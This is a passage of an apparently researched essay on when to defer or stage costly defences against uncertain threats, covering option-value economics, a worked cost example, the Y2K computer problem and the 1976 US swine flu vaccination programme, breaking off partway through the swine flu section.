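# Waiting for a Threat to Become Clear: Historical Cases of Deferred and Staged Preparedness, and Their Lessons for AI

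## What it means to defer or stage a defence, and when waiting has value

Preparedness is the work that a government, a firm or a household does before a harm arrives, in order to prevent or limit it. Much of this work, such as providing hospital beds, is needed every year, so its timing is not in question. Timing becomes difficult when the defence against a particular threat is expensive and nobody yet knows whether the threat is real or what form it will take. Building at once may waste money, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Computer managers faced this choice in the 1990s over programs that stored years as two digits, and health ministries faced it over new influenza strains in 1976 and again in the 2000s. Engineers in New Orleans, at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and along the Thames faced it over sea defences. In 2026, the owners of software in which AI systems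 are finding flaws face it too.

Climate policy has produced some of the clearest thinking about when to defer a defence, because the uncertainty there will last for decades. The economist Guthrie (2023) points out that a community may spend too much on adapting if climate change turns out milder than expected, or adapt too slowly if it turns out more severe. A planner who guards against only one of these errors will tend to make the other.

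### The terms

A homeowner notices a crack in an outside wall. The crack may be harmless, or the ground under the house may be sinking. Underpinning the foundations would protect the house only against sinking ground, so it is a threat-specific defence, meaning one that works against a single identified threat. A vaccine matched to one virus strain is another. Savings are a general defence, because they can pay for repairs to the wall, a leaking roof or a broken boiler. Hospital capacity and the ability to update software quickly are general defences on a larger scale.

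The homeowner defers if she puts off the underpinning until she knows more about the crack. She stages the work if she takes cheap first steps now, such as fitting a gauge across the crack and commissioning an engineer's drawings, and leaves the expensive digging for a later decision. Propping up the wall in the meantime would be an interim measure, which gives partial protection quickly while the full defence is undecided or unfinished.

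Whether she can safely wait depends on two lengths of time. Lead time runs from the decision to build a defence until the defence protects people, which here is the months it takes to find a builder and finish the work. Warning time runs from a recognisable sign of the threat until serious harm, which here is the time from the day the crack visibly widens to the day the wall becomes dangerous. She can wait for the sign and still be safe if the warning time is longer than the lead time. If it is shorter, even a clear sign comes too late for her to finish the repair before the wall becomes dangerous.

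A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that starts the next stage. The homeowner might decide today to call the builder if the gauge moves by five millimetres. Planners of coastal defences have developed this idea furthest, and the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences is based on it. Otago Regional Council's *Responding to change*, a diagram from New Zealand for a local adaptation strategy, distinguishes signals, triggers and thresholds. A signal shows that the present approach is under strain. A trigger shows that it is time to change the approach, or at least to consider a change. A threshold is the condition that the community has agreed it will not accept. The diagram also marks the lead time needed to put a new approach in place. A trigger is useful only if it comes at least that long before the threshold.

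Setting the trigger is a compromise between false alarms and acting too late. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, a paper on monitoring such plans, defines acting "on time" as early enough to prevent avoidable damage but not so early that it brings unnecessary costs. If the trigger for calling the builder is one millimetre, the ordinary movement of a house between summer and winter will set it off, and after a few false alarms the owner may start ignoring the gauge. A trigger of thirty millimetres will rarely cause a false alarm but may well leave no time to dig.

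Staging also depends on what the first step is. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot et al., 2018) describes adaptive plans as combining low-regret short-term actions with long-term options to use if necessary. The hard part is keeping the first step low-regret. If it costs nearly as much as the whole defence, or commits the planner to one design, there is little left to decide later.

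### Where the value of waiting comes from

Economists have studied such decisions in two separate literatures, one about developing wilderness and one about investing in factories. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied whether to develop land that no one could later restore. They argued that preserving the land has value beyond its expected benefits, because it keeps the choice open while information arrives. Economists call this the option value of waiting, or quasi-option value.

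Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the model in its simplest form. An owner can develop land or leave it in each of two periods, and land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The second-period benefits are uncertain until that period begins. Write B(1) for the second-period benefit if the land is developed and B(0) if it is not. An owner who must decide for both periods at the start can expect at most the larger of the two average benefits, max{E[B(1)], E[B(0)]}, where E stands for the expected value. An owner who waits can choose the larger benefit after learning both, which is worth E[max{B(1), B(0)}] on average. This is never less than the first amount, and the difference is the option value.

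Suppose developing a piece of land will bring either a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal probability, and leaving it alone brings nothing. Developing now is worth zero on average. An owner who first finds out which outcome to expect will develop only in the good case, for an average gain of 5. That gain comes entirely from being able to act on the information. Fisher stresses that it does not depend on any dislike of risk, since an owner indifferent to risk would gain it too.

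Research on when firms should build factories reached the same conclusion by a different route. The ordinary rule of investment is to build if the benefits exceed the costs. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, showed that this rule leaves out the value of waiting, which can be large for realistic figures. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Dixit and Pindyck, developed this into a general theory by analogy with financial options. A firm that can build a factory holds something like the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and building uses up that right. Fisher proved that their measure of the value of waiting is formally identical to the environmental one. He concluded that the option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting.

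The condition that waiting must bring new information is easy to forget, because "we need to know more" sounds like a reason to wait even when nobody is about to find out more. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, beside uncertainty and irreversibility. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already made the point more strongly, arguing that uncertainty should not affect the decision at all if it will not shrink soon.

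Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, also gave the most usable form of the rule, which is to commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. He noted the odd consequence that a project with a very large expected profit may be worth postponing while one with a small expected profit is worth starting today. The timing depends on how much the next period's news could change the decision, compared with the cost of waiting.

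The models so far favour waiting because they treat only the investment as irreversible. With defences, the harm can be irreversible too. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) considers both. Money spent on a policy cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but some damage cannot be undone, which is a reason to act now. In Pindyck's example, a $2 billion policy would end emissions of a pollutant. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a net gain of $0.5 billion from adopting it immediately, but waiting ten years to learn how harmful the pollutant is yields about $0.09 billion more. If the pollutant disappears naturally at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting immediately is better by $0.16 billion.

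In Pindyck's model, widening the range of possible harm while keeping the average the same makes waiting more attractive, because only the good outcome, in which the policy would have been a waste, affects the value of delay. This result holds for pollution, which builds up gradually and which a later policy can still stop, but it does not hold for every threat. A flood or an epidemic may strike during the wait, and a policy adopted afterwards cannot prevent the harm already done. For such threats, the calculation has to include the chance of a timely warning explicitly.

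British guidance from 2009 proposed using real options analysis for projects that combine uncertainty, flexibility and the potential to learn, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Real options analysis*. The guidance supplemented the Green Book, the Treasury's handbook for appraising public spending.

### A worked example

Suppose a defence costs a government C = 100 to build now, or C′ = 130 if it waits and then has to build in a rush. If the threat arrives and there is no defence, the loss is L = 1,000. The threat is real with probability p = 0.2. If it is real, q is the probability that the warning time exceeds the lead time, so that the rushed defence is ready before the threat arrives. The figures are invented, and the monetary units are arbitrary.

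Acting now costs 100 whatever happens. Never building would cost 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 on average, so the defence passes the ordinary test of benefits against costs. The expected cost of waiting is

p × [q × C′ + (1 − q) × L].

If the warning is reliable (q = 0.9), the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (117 + 100), or about 43, less than half the cost of building now. If the warning is no better than a coin toss (q = 0.5), the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (65 + 500) = 113, and the government should build now. The two choices cost the same when q is about 0.57.

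Bernanke's rule gives the same answer with a different calculation. Building now has a 0.8 chance of proving a mistake that costs 100, so waiting saves the government an expected 80. The cost of delay is the extra expense of a rushed defence plus the uncovered part of the loss, each weighted by its probability. This cost is about 23 when q = 0.9 and 93 when q = 0.5.

People who disagree about whether to prepare usually argue about p, but in this example their disagreement often matters less than they suppose. At q = 0.9, waiting is cheaper until p reaches about 0.46, so an official who thinks the threat has a 10% chance of being real and one who thinks it has a 40% chance should both wait. At q = 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.18, so the first official should still wait but the second should prepare now.

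Suppose the government spends 15 on a first step that raises q from 0.5 to 0.9, such as improving detection or finishing the design so that construction can start the day a warning arrives. The total is then 15 + 43, or about 58, compared with 100 for building now and 113 for simply waiting. If the step raised q only to 0.6, the total would be about 111, and building now would be better. At a price of 15, the first step costs less than building now only if it raises q above roughly 0.66.

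The comparison so far has favoured early action by assuming that a defence built today will suit the threat that eventually comes. Vaccine makers cannot count on this, since the strain that spreads may differ from the one they prepared for. If the early defence fails to fit the real threat 30% of the time, acting now has an expected cost of 100 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 160.

| Choice | Expected cost |
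|---|---|
| Build now, defence certain to fit | 100 |
| Build now, 30% chance of a misfit | 160 |
| Wait, q = 0.5 | 113 |
| Wait, q = 0.9 | 43 |
| Spend 15 to raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, then wait | 58 |

With the misfit, waiting is better than building now, even with only a coin-toss warning. The figure of 160 for building now is somewhat harsh, because it assumes that a government with the wrong defence cannot build another. If it could still rush out a new one on the same coin-toss warning, building now would cost about 134, which is still more than 113. The possibility of a misfit counts against threat-specific defences in particular. A general defence may do less against any one threat, but less of it is wasted if the government guesses wrong about which threat is coming.

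The calculation treats a loss of 1,000 as ten times as bad as a loss of 100, but a society that could not recover from the larger loss would be right to pay more than ten times as much to avoid it. The calculation also assumes that p and q are known. In real cases q is harder to estimate than p, because it depends on how fast the builder works, whether anyone is watching for the sign, and whether officials act when they see it.

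### Judging in advance and in hindsight

A decision can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time and still turn out badly, or be unreasonable and turn out well. In the worked example, a government that waits with q = 0.5, when an early defence would have fitted, has chosen the course with the higher expected cost, 113 against 100. But disaster follows only if the threat is real and the warning fails, which happens one time in ten. The other nine times, the government avoids the great loss, and its officials can cite the result as evidence that they were right to wait. A government that waits with q = 0.9 has chosen well, but one time in fifty it still suffers the full loss of 1,000 and very probably faces an inquiry.

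The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. Better evidence is the information the decision-makers had at the time, including their advisers' probability estimates, the lead times manufacturers quoted, and the warnings they received, with the date of each. An estimate can itself be unreasonable, so a low one does not always excuse a decision to wait.

A successful defence can also make the threat it stopped look exaggerated, a problem that writers on disasters call the preparedness paradox. Suppose the government in the example builds at once and the defence fits. No disaster follows in the 80% of cases where the threat was never real, and none follows in the other 20% because the defence holds. An observer who sees only that no disaster happened cannot tell which case it was. Many observers will still conclude that the danger was exaggerated, and will remember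 that when the government next asks for money.

Sometimes a threat leaves traces that show whether the defence was needed, such as water standing high against a new wall. Where it leaves none, the best remaining evidence comes from people who faced the same threat and did not build a defence. Before the year 2000, for example, some organisations chose to "fix on failure", leaving their computers alone and repairing them only when they broke. Their experience can be compared with that of organisations that made repairs in advance.

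## The Year 2000 computer problem

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, allows that comparison on a very large scale. Governments and firms in English-speaking countries spent years repairing their computers before 1 January 2000, while many organisations elsewhere started late or did little. Almost everyone had only minor trouble. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted a great deal of money.

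### The fault and why it lasted

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. A program stored 1968 as 68 and assumed the 19. This worked until users began entering dates after 1999. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, which the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published in February 1999, gives the example of the period from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005. The period is seven years, but a program that reads 05 as 1905 calculates a gap of 93 years, and any mortgage interest it works out from that figure will also be wrong.

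A program with this fault might stop, print something absurd, or keep producing plausible but wrong figures that nobody noticed for months.

The original programmers assumed that their systems would be scrapped long before 2000, but their successors kept updating the old programs. Even after memory became cheap, the change to four-digit years was slow because new programs still had to exchange data with old ones. Managers also had reasons to avoid repairs. The Senate committee explained that repairs competed for money with new products, shareholders could see no return on them, and few people wanted their names on a repair project that might fail.

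Everyone knew when the year 2000 would arrive, so this waiting did not bring the kind of information that makes waiting worthwhile. The cheapest time to switch to four-digit years was when programmers were already rewriting a program.

### The repairs

The most thorough repair was to rewrite programs and their stored data to use four-digit years. This fixed the fault permanently, but programmers had to find every place where a program read, compared or printed a date, convert the stored records, and change every other program that used those records.

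Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left the years in the data as two digits and added a rule for choosing the century, based on a pivot year. With a pivot of 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It then correctly calculates the period in the Senate committee's example, from 1998 to 2005, as seven years. Other programmers chose a later pivot. An article in The Conversation describes systems that read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999.

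| Stored year | Meaning with a pivot of 20 | Meaning with a pivot of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 05 | 2005 | 2005 |
| 20 | 1920 | 2020 |
| 30 | 1930 | 2030 |

A window expires when the calendar reaches the pivot. A program with a pivot of 20 would calculate the length of a one-year loan made in 2019 as minus 99 years, because it would read the repayment year as 1920. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned of this. It also warned that two systems with different pivots can assign the same two-digit year to different centuries when they exchange data, as they would with the stored year 30 in the table.

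When the fault was in the hardware, owners usually had to replace the equipment. The quickest measure was to turn a machine's clock back. The years 1972 and 2000 have the same calendar, so a machine set back 28 years shows the right weekdays, but anyone using its dates has to add 28 years. Windowing and clock rollbacks were both forms of staging.

### Timetable and cost

Computer specialists had discussed the fault since the 1980s, but politicians paid little attention until the late 1990s. In 1996, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of its likely effects and urged President Clinton to appoint an aide to direct federal repairs. Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, under John Koskinen, and the Senate set up its special committee that April. In October, Congress passed a law limiting the liability of companies that shared information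 about the problem in good faith.

Most other countries began preparing later. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen recalled that probably half of them were unsure why they were there. At a second UN meeting in June 1999, more than 170 countries took part, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

Estimates of repair costs vary widely. The Senate committee collected most of the estimates in the table below. The last two come from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which governments set up under UN auspices with World Bank money, and from a Gulf Times article that attributes its range to the Center.

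| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner, a consultancy | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
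| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| The same centre, according to Gulf Times | World | $300–500 billion |

These bodies may all have counted different things, because there was no agreed method. Many organisations counted their lines of code and allowed a dollar for each. The Commerce Department noted at the time that some of the spending went on machines and software that firms would have bought a few years later anyway. The extra cost was therefore lower than the totals, but nobody measured by how much.

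### What happened in January 2000

There were many failures, most of them trivial. The Senate committee listed hundreds, though it could not verify each one or be sure that the date fault had caused it. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in payments by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, by one day. Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down. Some shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software. The most serious American failure on the list was in the ground station of a military intelligence satellite system.

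Some of the repairs caused new faults. In Manatee County, Florida, Y2K changes filled 20,000 customers' water bills with unrelated data, and the corrected bills arrived a month late. A telephone company had to reprint part of its Milwaukee directory after its new Y2K-compliant software introduced errors. A complete comparison of repairing with waiting would have to include such damage.

The list is probably far from complete, because firms had no reason to publicise faults they had already corrected. Thirty-two governments reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in many of their countries. These gaps matter less for the most serious failures, such as a national power cut or a banking collapse, which nobody could have hidden.

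### Would fix on failure have been enough?

The Senate committee judged that the spending was justified, arguing that the evidence from 1998 and early 1999 showed a real threat, with consequences too serious to justify a smaller effort. The committee was partly assessing its own work, but it at least judged the decision by the evidence available at the time.

In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed on the same ground. He accepted that organisations should repair a few mission-critical systems in advance, but argued that evidence available early in 1999 was enough to support fix on failure for most others. He had published sceptical newspaper columns in November 1998 and September 1999, so he was not relying on hindsight.

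He begins by arguing that software had always contained faults, which organisations had learned to work around. Engineers gave critical systems independent backups or designed them to fail safely, as railway crossing gates do by dropping shut when the power goes off. Programmers knew that date calculations were error-prone, and leap years must have caused many errors that staff repaired without anyone outside noticing.

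Quiggin's most specific evidence came from accounting programs. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so these programs had to handle the new date months early. Gartner expected about 35% of failures to occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of that year. Nobody had reported a critical failure by the middle of 1999. Quiggin argued that, since Gartner's figures implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero.

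The absence of critical failures in 1999 is good evidence against a general collapse, but it does not rule out a few serious failures. If the true expected number of critical failures that year had been three, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none, and the same rate would have produced five or six in 2000. The early failures were also an uneven sample, because accounting programs process future dates, while the controls of a pump or a signal use the current date and would not encounter 2000 until it arrived. Gartner's forecast, which the Senate committee reprinted, showed a separate spike for embedded systems, the small computers built into other equipment.

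Y2K failures seemed rare in 1999 partly because the public did not hear about many of them. In surveys taken before the rollover, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, which weakens the claim that little was failing. The figure also supports Quiggin's view that staff could repair most failures before customers noticed them. The President's Council explained the figure the same way.

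Small firms are his most persuasive example. The United States had over 23 million of them, and few reported trouble even though many had done little. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, a British business group that had campaigned for repairs, accepted the point. In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) wrote that small organisations had simpler problems and could write invoices by hand while somebody mended the program. The firms on the Senate committee's list fit that description. A small trucking firm in Portland, for example, lost access to its accounts because it had not installed an upgrade. It could recover quickly only because the supplier had already written the upgrade, so fix on failure still depended on repairs that somebody else had made in advance.

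The case for waiting depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose checking a system costs $5,000 and an unchecked system has a one in twenty chance of failing. Checking is then worth the money only if a failure would cost more than $100,000. A shop that had to write its invoices by hand for a week would lose much less than that, but a medical laboratory could easily lose more, because blood samples spoil and urgent tests cannot wait. A software engineer who worked on such laboratories' systems in the late 1990s made this point in a comment on *Y2K*, Quiggin's essay for the 25th anniversary. He had found faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland.

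Quiggin replied that his critics were proving his point. The advice to make repairs was sensible for programmers in large organisations with date-dependent systems, he said, but others had followed it where it made no sense. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly published reports and had no such systems, yet the recommended response included checking the microwave ovens. He pressed the board, with some success, to put more effort into general risk management, a broad defence rather than a threat-specific one.

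Neither side says much about a weakness of fix on failure that appears only when everyone adopts it. A single firm can hire a programmer when its payroll fails, but thousands of firms whose payrolls fail in the same week will compete for the same programmers. Forecasters in 1996 expected a shortage of programmers even for repairs spread over several years. The shortage did not develop, but in 1997 or 1998 a manager planning to wait could not have counted on that.

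Guenier defended the spending by comparing it to fire insurance. People who did nothing, he argued, were lucky in the same way as an uninsured householder whose house does not burn down. He pointed out that insurers had refused to cover Y2K losses except on near-impossible terms. Their refusal shows that they could not estimate the risk, or feared claims from everyone at once, but not that the expected loss was large. The comparison also does not settle how much to spend, since a householder can reasonably buy insurance and still refuse an excessive premium.

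Managers also had personal reasons to overspend. Quiggin pointed out that a manager who recommended waiting would earn little credit if all went well and might be blamed or sued if a system failed. A manager who recommended repairing everything could credit the repairs if few problems appeared in January. Congress evidently thought the legal risk was real, because in July 1999 it passed a law to discourage frivolous Y2K lawsuits. These incentives make it likely that some of the spending was excessive, but they don't show how much. Neither the Australian nor the American government compared the costs and benefits of its programme afterwards.

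### Why late starters did well

Italy is Quiggin's main example among countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. That November, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from Italy for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious problems. Quiggin thought it absurd to attribute this to Italy having few computers. If the official account was right, old programs should have made the fault worse in less advanced countries.

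By Quiggin's own description, however, Italy did make repairs, but limited them to critical systems, which is close to what he recommended. Guenier added that large companies in Italy and Spain had treated Y2K as a global problem and acted on it, whatever their governments did. The Senate committee also reported failures in Italy, where automated systems in the Naples and Venice courthouses broke down and a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999. Italy's experience therefore supports repairing critical systems and waiting on the others, but it is weak evidence for doing nothing.

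The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad had surprised it, and offered several explanations. Late starters had used tools and lessons from the countries ahead of them, and had done more in the last two months of 1999 than observers realised. Multinational companies had repaired their own foreign sites and pressed others in the host countries to prepare. Organisations that ran out of time had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty, and many had turned back the clocks on their computers.

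The best evidence that late starters benefited from tools developed by others is the fall in repair prices. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that repairs to business programs on large computers cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that forecasters expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents as automated tools improved. Repairing a 300,000-line accounting program would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the 1996 price, but only about $9,000 at three cents a line. Late starters also learned which kinds of equipment others had already tested and found harmless.

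The explanation based on manual operation partly supports Quiggin's case, because an organisation that keeps staff on duty, lets a system fail and works by hand during the repair is using fix on failure with some planning. Clock rollbacks may also explain some of the calm, but they did not remove the fault.

Quiggin had two objections to the idea that late starters relied on others' work. If safety required checking vast numbers of individual devices, as the official account held, no country could have borrowed that work. And if borrowing did work, Australia should have copied Italy. The fall in prices answers the first objection for software, where one good tool can repair millions of lines of code, but not for devices. The second objection is reasonable for any single country but not for all of them, because someone had to pay the early prices before the tools could improve. The International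 Y2K Cooperation Center said that the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could not risk waiting. Yet its own index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The centre attributed the gap to several causes, including later starts and less visible costs in some countries. Those causes are hard to accept as a full explanation for a difference of almost 160 times, which probably also reflects some overspending by the highest spenders.

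### What people learned during 1999

Knowledge about embedded chips, which had inspired the worst fears about power stations, lifts and telephone exchanges, changed the most. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail, or 20,000 to 30,000 per million. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 reduced the forecast to 0.001%, or 10 per million.

Quiggin had earlier made an argument that pointed the same way. A device that loses its date whenever someone changes the battery cannot depend critically on knowing the date, or it would already have failed. The argument is convincing for a lift or a microwave oven, but less so for equipment that takes its date from a central computer, and engineers still had to find out which kind each piece of equipment was. The International Y2K Cooperation Center noted that "failure" in such equipment often meant a missing or incorrect report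 to managers while the service continued, and that people too seldom asked what a failure would do.

By the last quarter of 1999, this information was of little use to the organisations that had spent the most. US federal agencies had faced a March deadline for repairs, and a bank that began in 1996 could not recover the money it had spent testing its equipment. The information could still help organisations that had not yet checked their minor devices or signed contracts to replace them, and governments that were deciding about evacuations and travel warnings. Several Western governments quietly dropped plans to withdraw diplomats from Eastern Europe, although the countries there had done little more to repair their systems. Large organisations seem to have been less flexible. Guenier wrote that he knew of none that had scaled down its project as it learned more.

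Earlier testing would have made the information about vulnerable chips more useful. The date fault had a deadline that everyone knew, unlike the software flaws that AI systems found in 2026, which an attacker can use at any time. Waiting alone would not have shown how many chips were vulnerable, because somebody had to test them. A large, shared programme of sample tests in 1997 could have been a cheap first stage, followed by replacing equipment. Instead, organisations tested much of the same equipment separately, and many kept the results private for legal or commercial reasons.

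### The part left until 2020

Windowing postponed part of the work. O'Gara (2020) quoted a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing. Programmers expected these systems to be gone by 2020, but some were still running and their owners had forgotten about the window.

Ducklin (2020), in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, described windowing as moving the fault instead of fixing it. Dylan Mulvin of the London School of Economics told *New Scientist* that this made it the worst possible solution. Grossman (2020) thought it was unfair to call the old work lazy. Some systems could not be taken offline, others had lost the people who understood them, and others were too fragile to change. She argued that windowing may have been the only option for these systems.

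Windowing could also be the better choice on cost alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a window costs 20, a full rewrite costs 100, and one system in five is still in use when the window expires. The window followed by a late rewrite then costs 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 40 on average, plus any losses from systems that fail because nobody remembers the expiry date. But the plan needed a trigger, such as a diary entry for 2018, and many owners apparently had none. The computer scientist Peter Neumann's temporary repair to the two-digit years in his own mail system failed even sooner, on 1 January 2001.

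The claim that windowing caused a wave of failures in January 2020 is harder to support. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) quoted the programmer Jef Poskanzer, who said that a "non-trivial number" of systems with a pivot of 20 had begun to read the year as 1920. He may have been right, but the most publicized failures do not clearly support his claim.

New York's parking meters were the best-known example. They stopped accepting cards, though drivers could still pay with coins or a mobile app. CBS New York's *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* (2020) reported the city transport department's explanation that the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020, which the supplier had never updated. The supplier, Flowbird, said in a statement released by New York City (2020) that an anti-fraud security setting had disabled card payments. The two explanations may describe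 the same setting, and neither involves a program confusing 2020 with 1920. Ducklin also doubted that this was a Y2K-type fault, partly because he understood that the meters had failed on 2 January. Flowbird's statement gives the date as 1 January, so that reason does not hold, but an expiry date that nobody updated is still the likelier cause.

*The pull of the present* (2020) quotes *New Scientist* on other failures. Thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts because of a clock fault, which windowing could have caused, though this is unproven. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight on 1 January, and its developers issued a fix within a day. The cause is unclear, but a game released in 2019 is unlikely to contain a repair from 1999.

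The failure in Splunk, a program that searches computer records, has the fullest explanation. According to Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, the software recognised two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1, so it worked for 1990 to 2019 but rejected 20. This was in effect a window, though Splunk did not describe it as a Y2K repair, and the company was founded only in 2003. The same file would also have stopped the software from recognising dates in Unix time, a running count of seconds, from 13 September 2020. Programmers in the 2000s were evidently still choosing date formats that would stop working after a set date.

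More of these dates lie ahead. Systems that treat 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s will misread 2051 as 1951. Many older Unix systems count the seconds since 1 January 1970 in a 32-bit number that will overflow in 2038. One programmer who commented on Quiggin's essay was already changing the equipment he worked on to use either a 64-bit number, which will last about 290 billion years, or a 32-bit number that can't be negative, which will run out in 2106.

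## The 1976 swine flu vaccination in the United States

Unlike the programmers who knew when the year 2000 bug would strike, American health officials in 1976 had to prepare for an influenza virus without knowing whether it would spread. They ordered vaccine for the whole population and began vaccinating people that autumn. No pandemic came, and they stopped after eleven weeks because the vaccine appeared to be causing a rare form of paralysis.

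Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following January, asked two Harvard academics to draw lessons from the episode: Richard Neustadt, who studied presidential decision-making, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. They reconstructed the decisions from official files and interviews with the participants in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza in the camp was the Victoria strain, the ordinary flu of that winter. But on 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu, which normally infects pigs, in four cases, including the dead man's.

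Both of the virus's surface proteins, which antibodies recognise, differed from those of the Victoria strain, so immunity to ordinary flu would not help. A similar virus had circulated among people until the 1920s, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Scientists also linked it to the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

Many specialists already expected a pandemic. The last two, in 1957 and 1968, had come eleven years apart, and that same week Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, warned in the *New York Times* that another was due. The theory that pandemics came in regular cycles rested on very few cases. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review in which the gaps between definite pandemics ranged from 10 to 49 years.

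Investigators then looked for more cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases at the time, later gave a figure of about 200 and described the illness as mostly mild. Either number meant that the virus could pass between people, but an Army camp is an unusually good place for a virus to spread. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that about a third of the 19,000 people at the camp were new recruits. Searches of the surrounding towns, other Army camps and foreign countries found no human outbreak. By early March, the evidence was one death, about a dozen other illnesses and a few hundred infections, all in one camp.

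### One decision in place of several

The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure aloud. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, nobody at the meeting thought the virus was as dangerous as the 1918 virus.

The decision whether to order swine flu vaccine could not wait. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next winter's supply of Victoria vaccine. They were about to slaughter their roosters, as they did every year, and could not then have resumed production for several months, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by David Sencer, CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme. Ordering at once also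 offered a chance to have vaccine ready before a pandemic, which the country had failed to do in 1957 and 1968.

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the committee, accepted that manufacturers should make the vaccine, but he asked at what point officials would stop preparing to inject everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who attended recalled that nobody answered him. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question, and the committee agreed only that production should go ahead and that someone should plan how to give the vaccine.

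Three days later, Sencer finished a memorandum for his superiors. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended that the government buy vaccine for all 213 million Americans and inject it within three months. He estimated the cost at $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. The deadline for ordering eggs was two weeks away, and Sencer presented buying the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision to be made by then.

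Officials expressed less uncertainty as the proposal moved up through the government. After meeting Sencer, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans. President Gerald Ford insisted on hearing from outside scientists. On 24 March, he asked a room of them for a show of hands on the proposal, and every hand went up. Alexander was absent because no one had put him on the invitation list. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and Congress soon provided the money.

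James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, asked about ordering the vaccine immediately and deciding later how to use it. Someone in the health department told him that air travel would spread the virus too quickly. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, remembered thinking "So why decide twice?" Officials also feared blame, a motive similar to that of the Y2K managers who repaired everything. A senior colleague had warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

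### Dosage, insurance and delay

Officials hoped to start vaccinating in July. Two problems prevented this, and both had given some warning in the spring.

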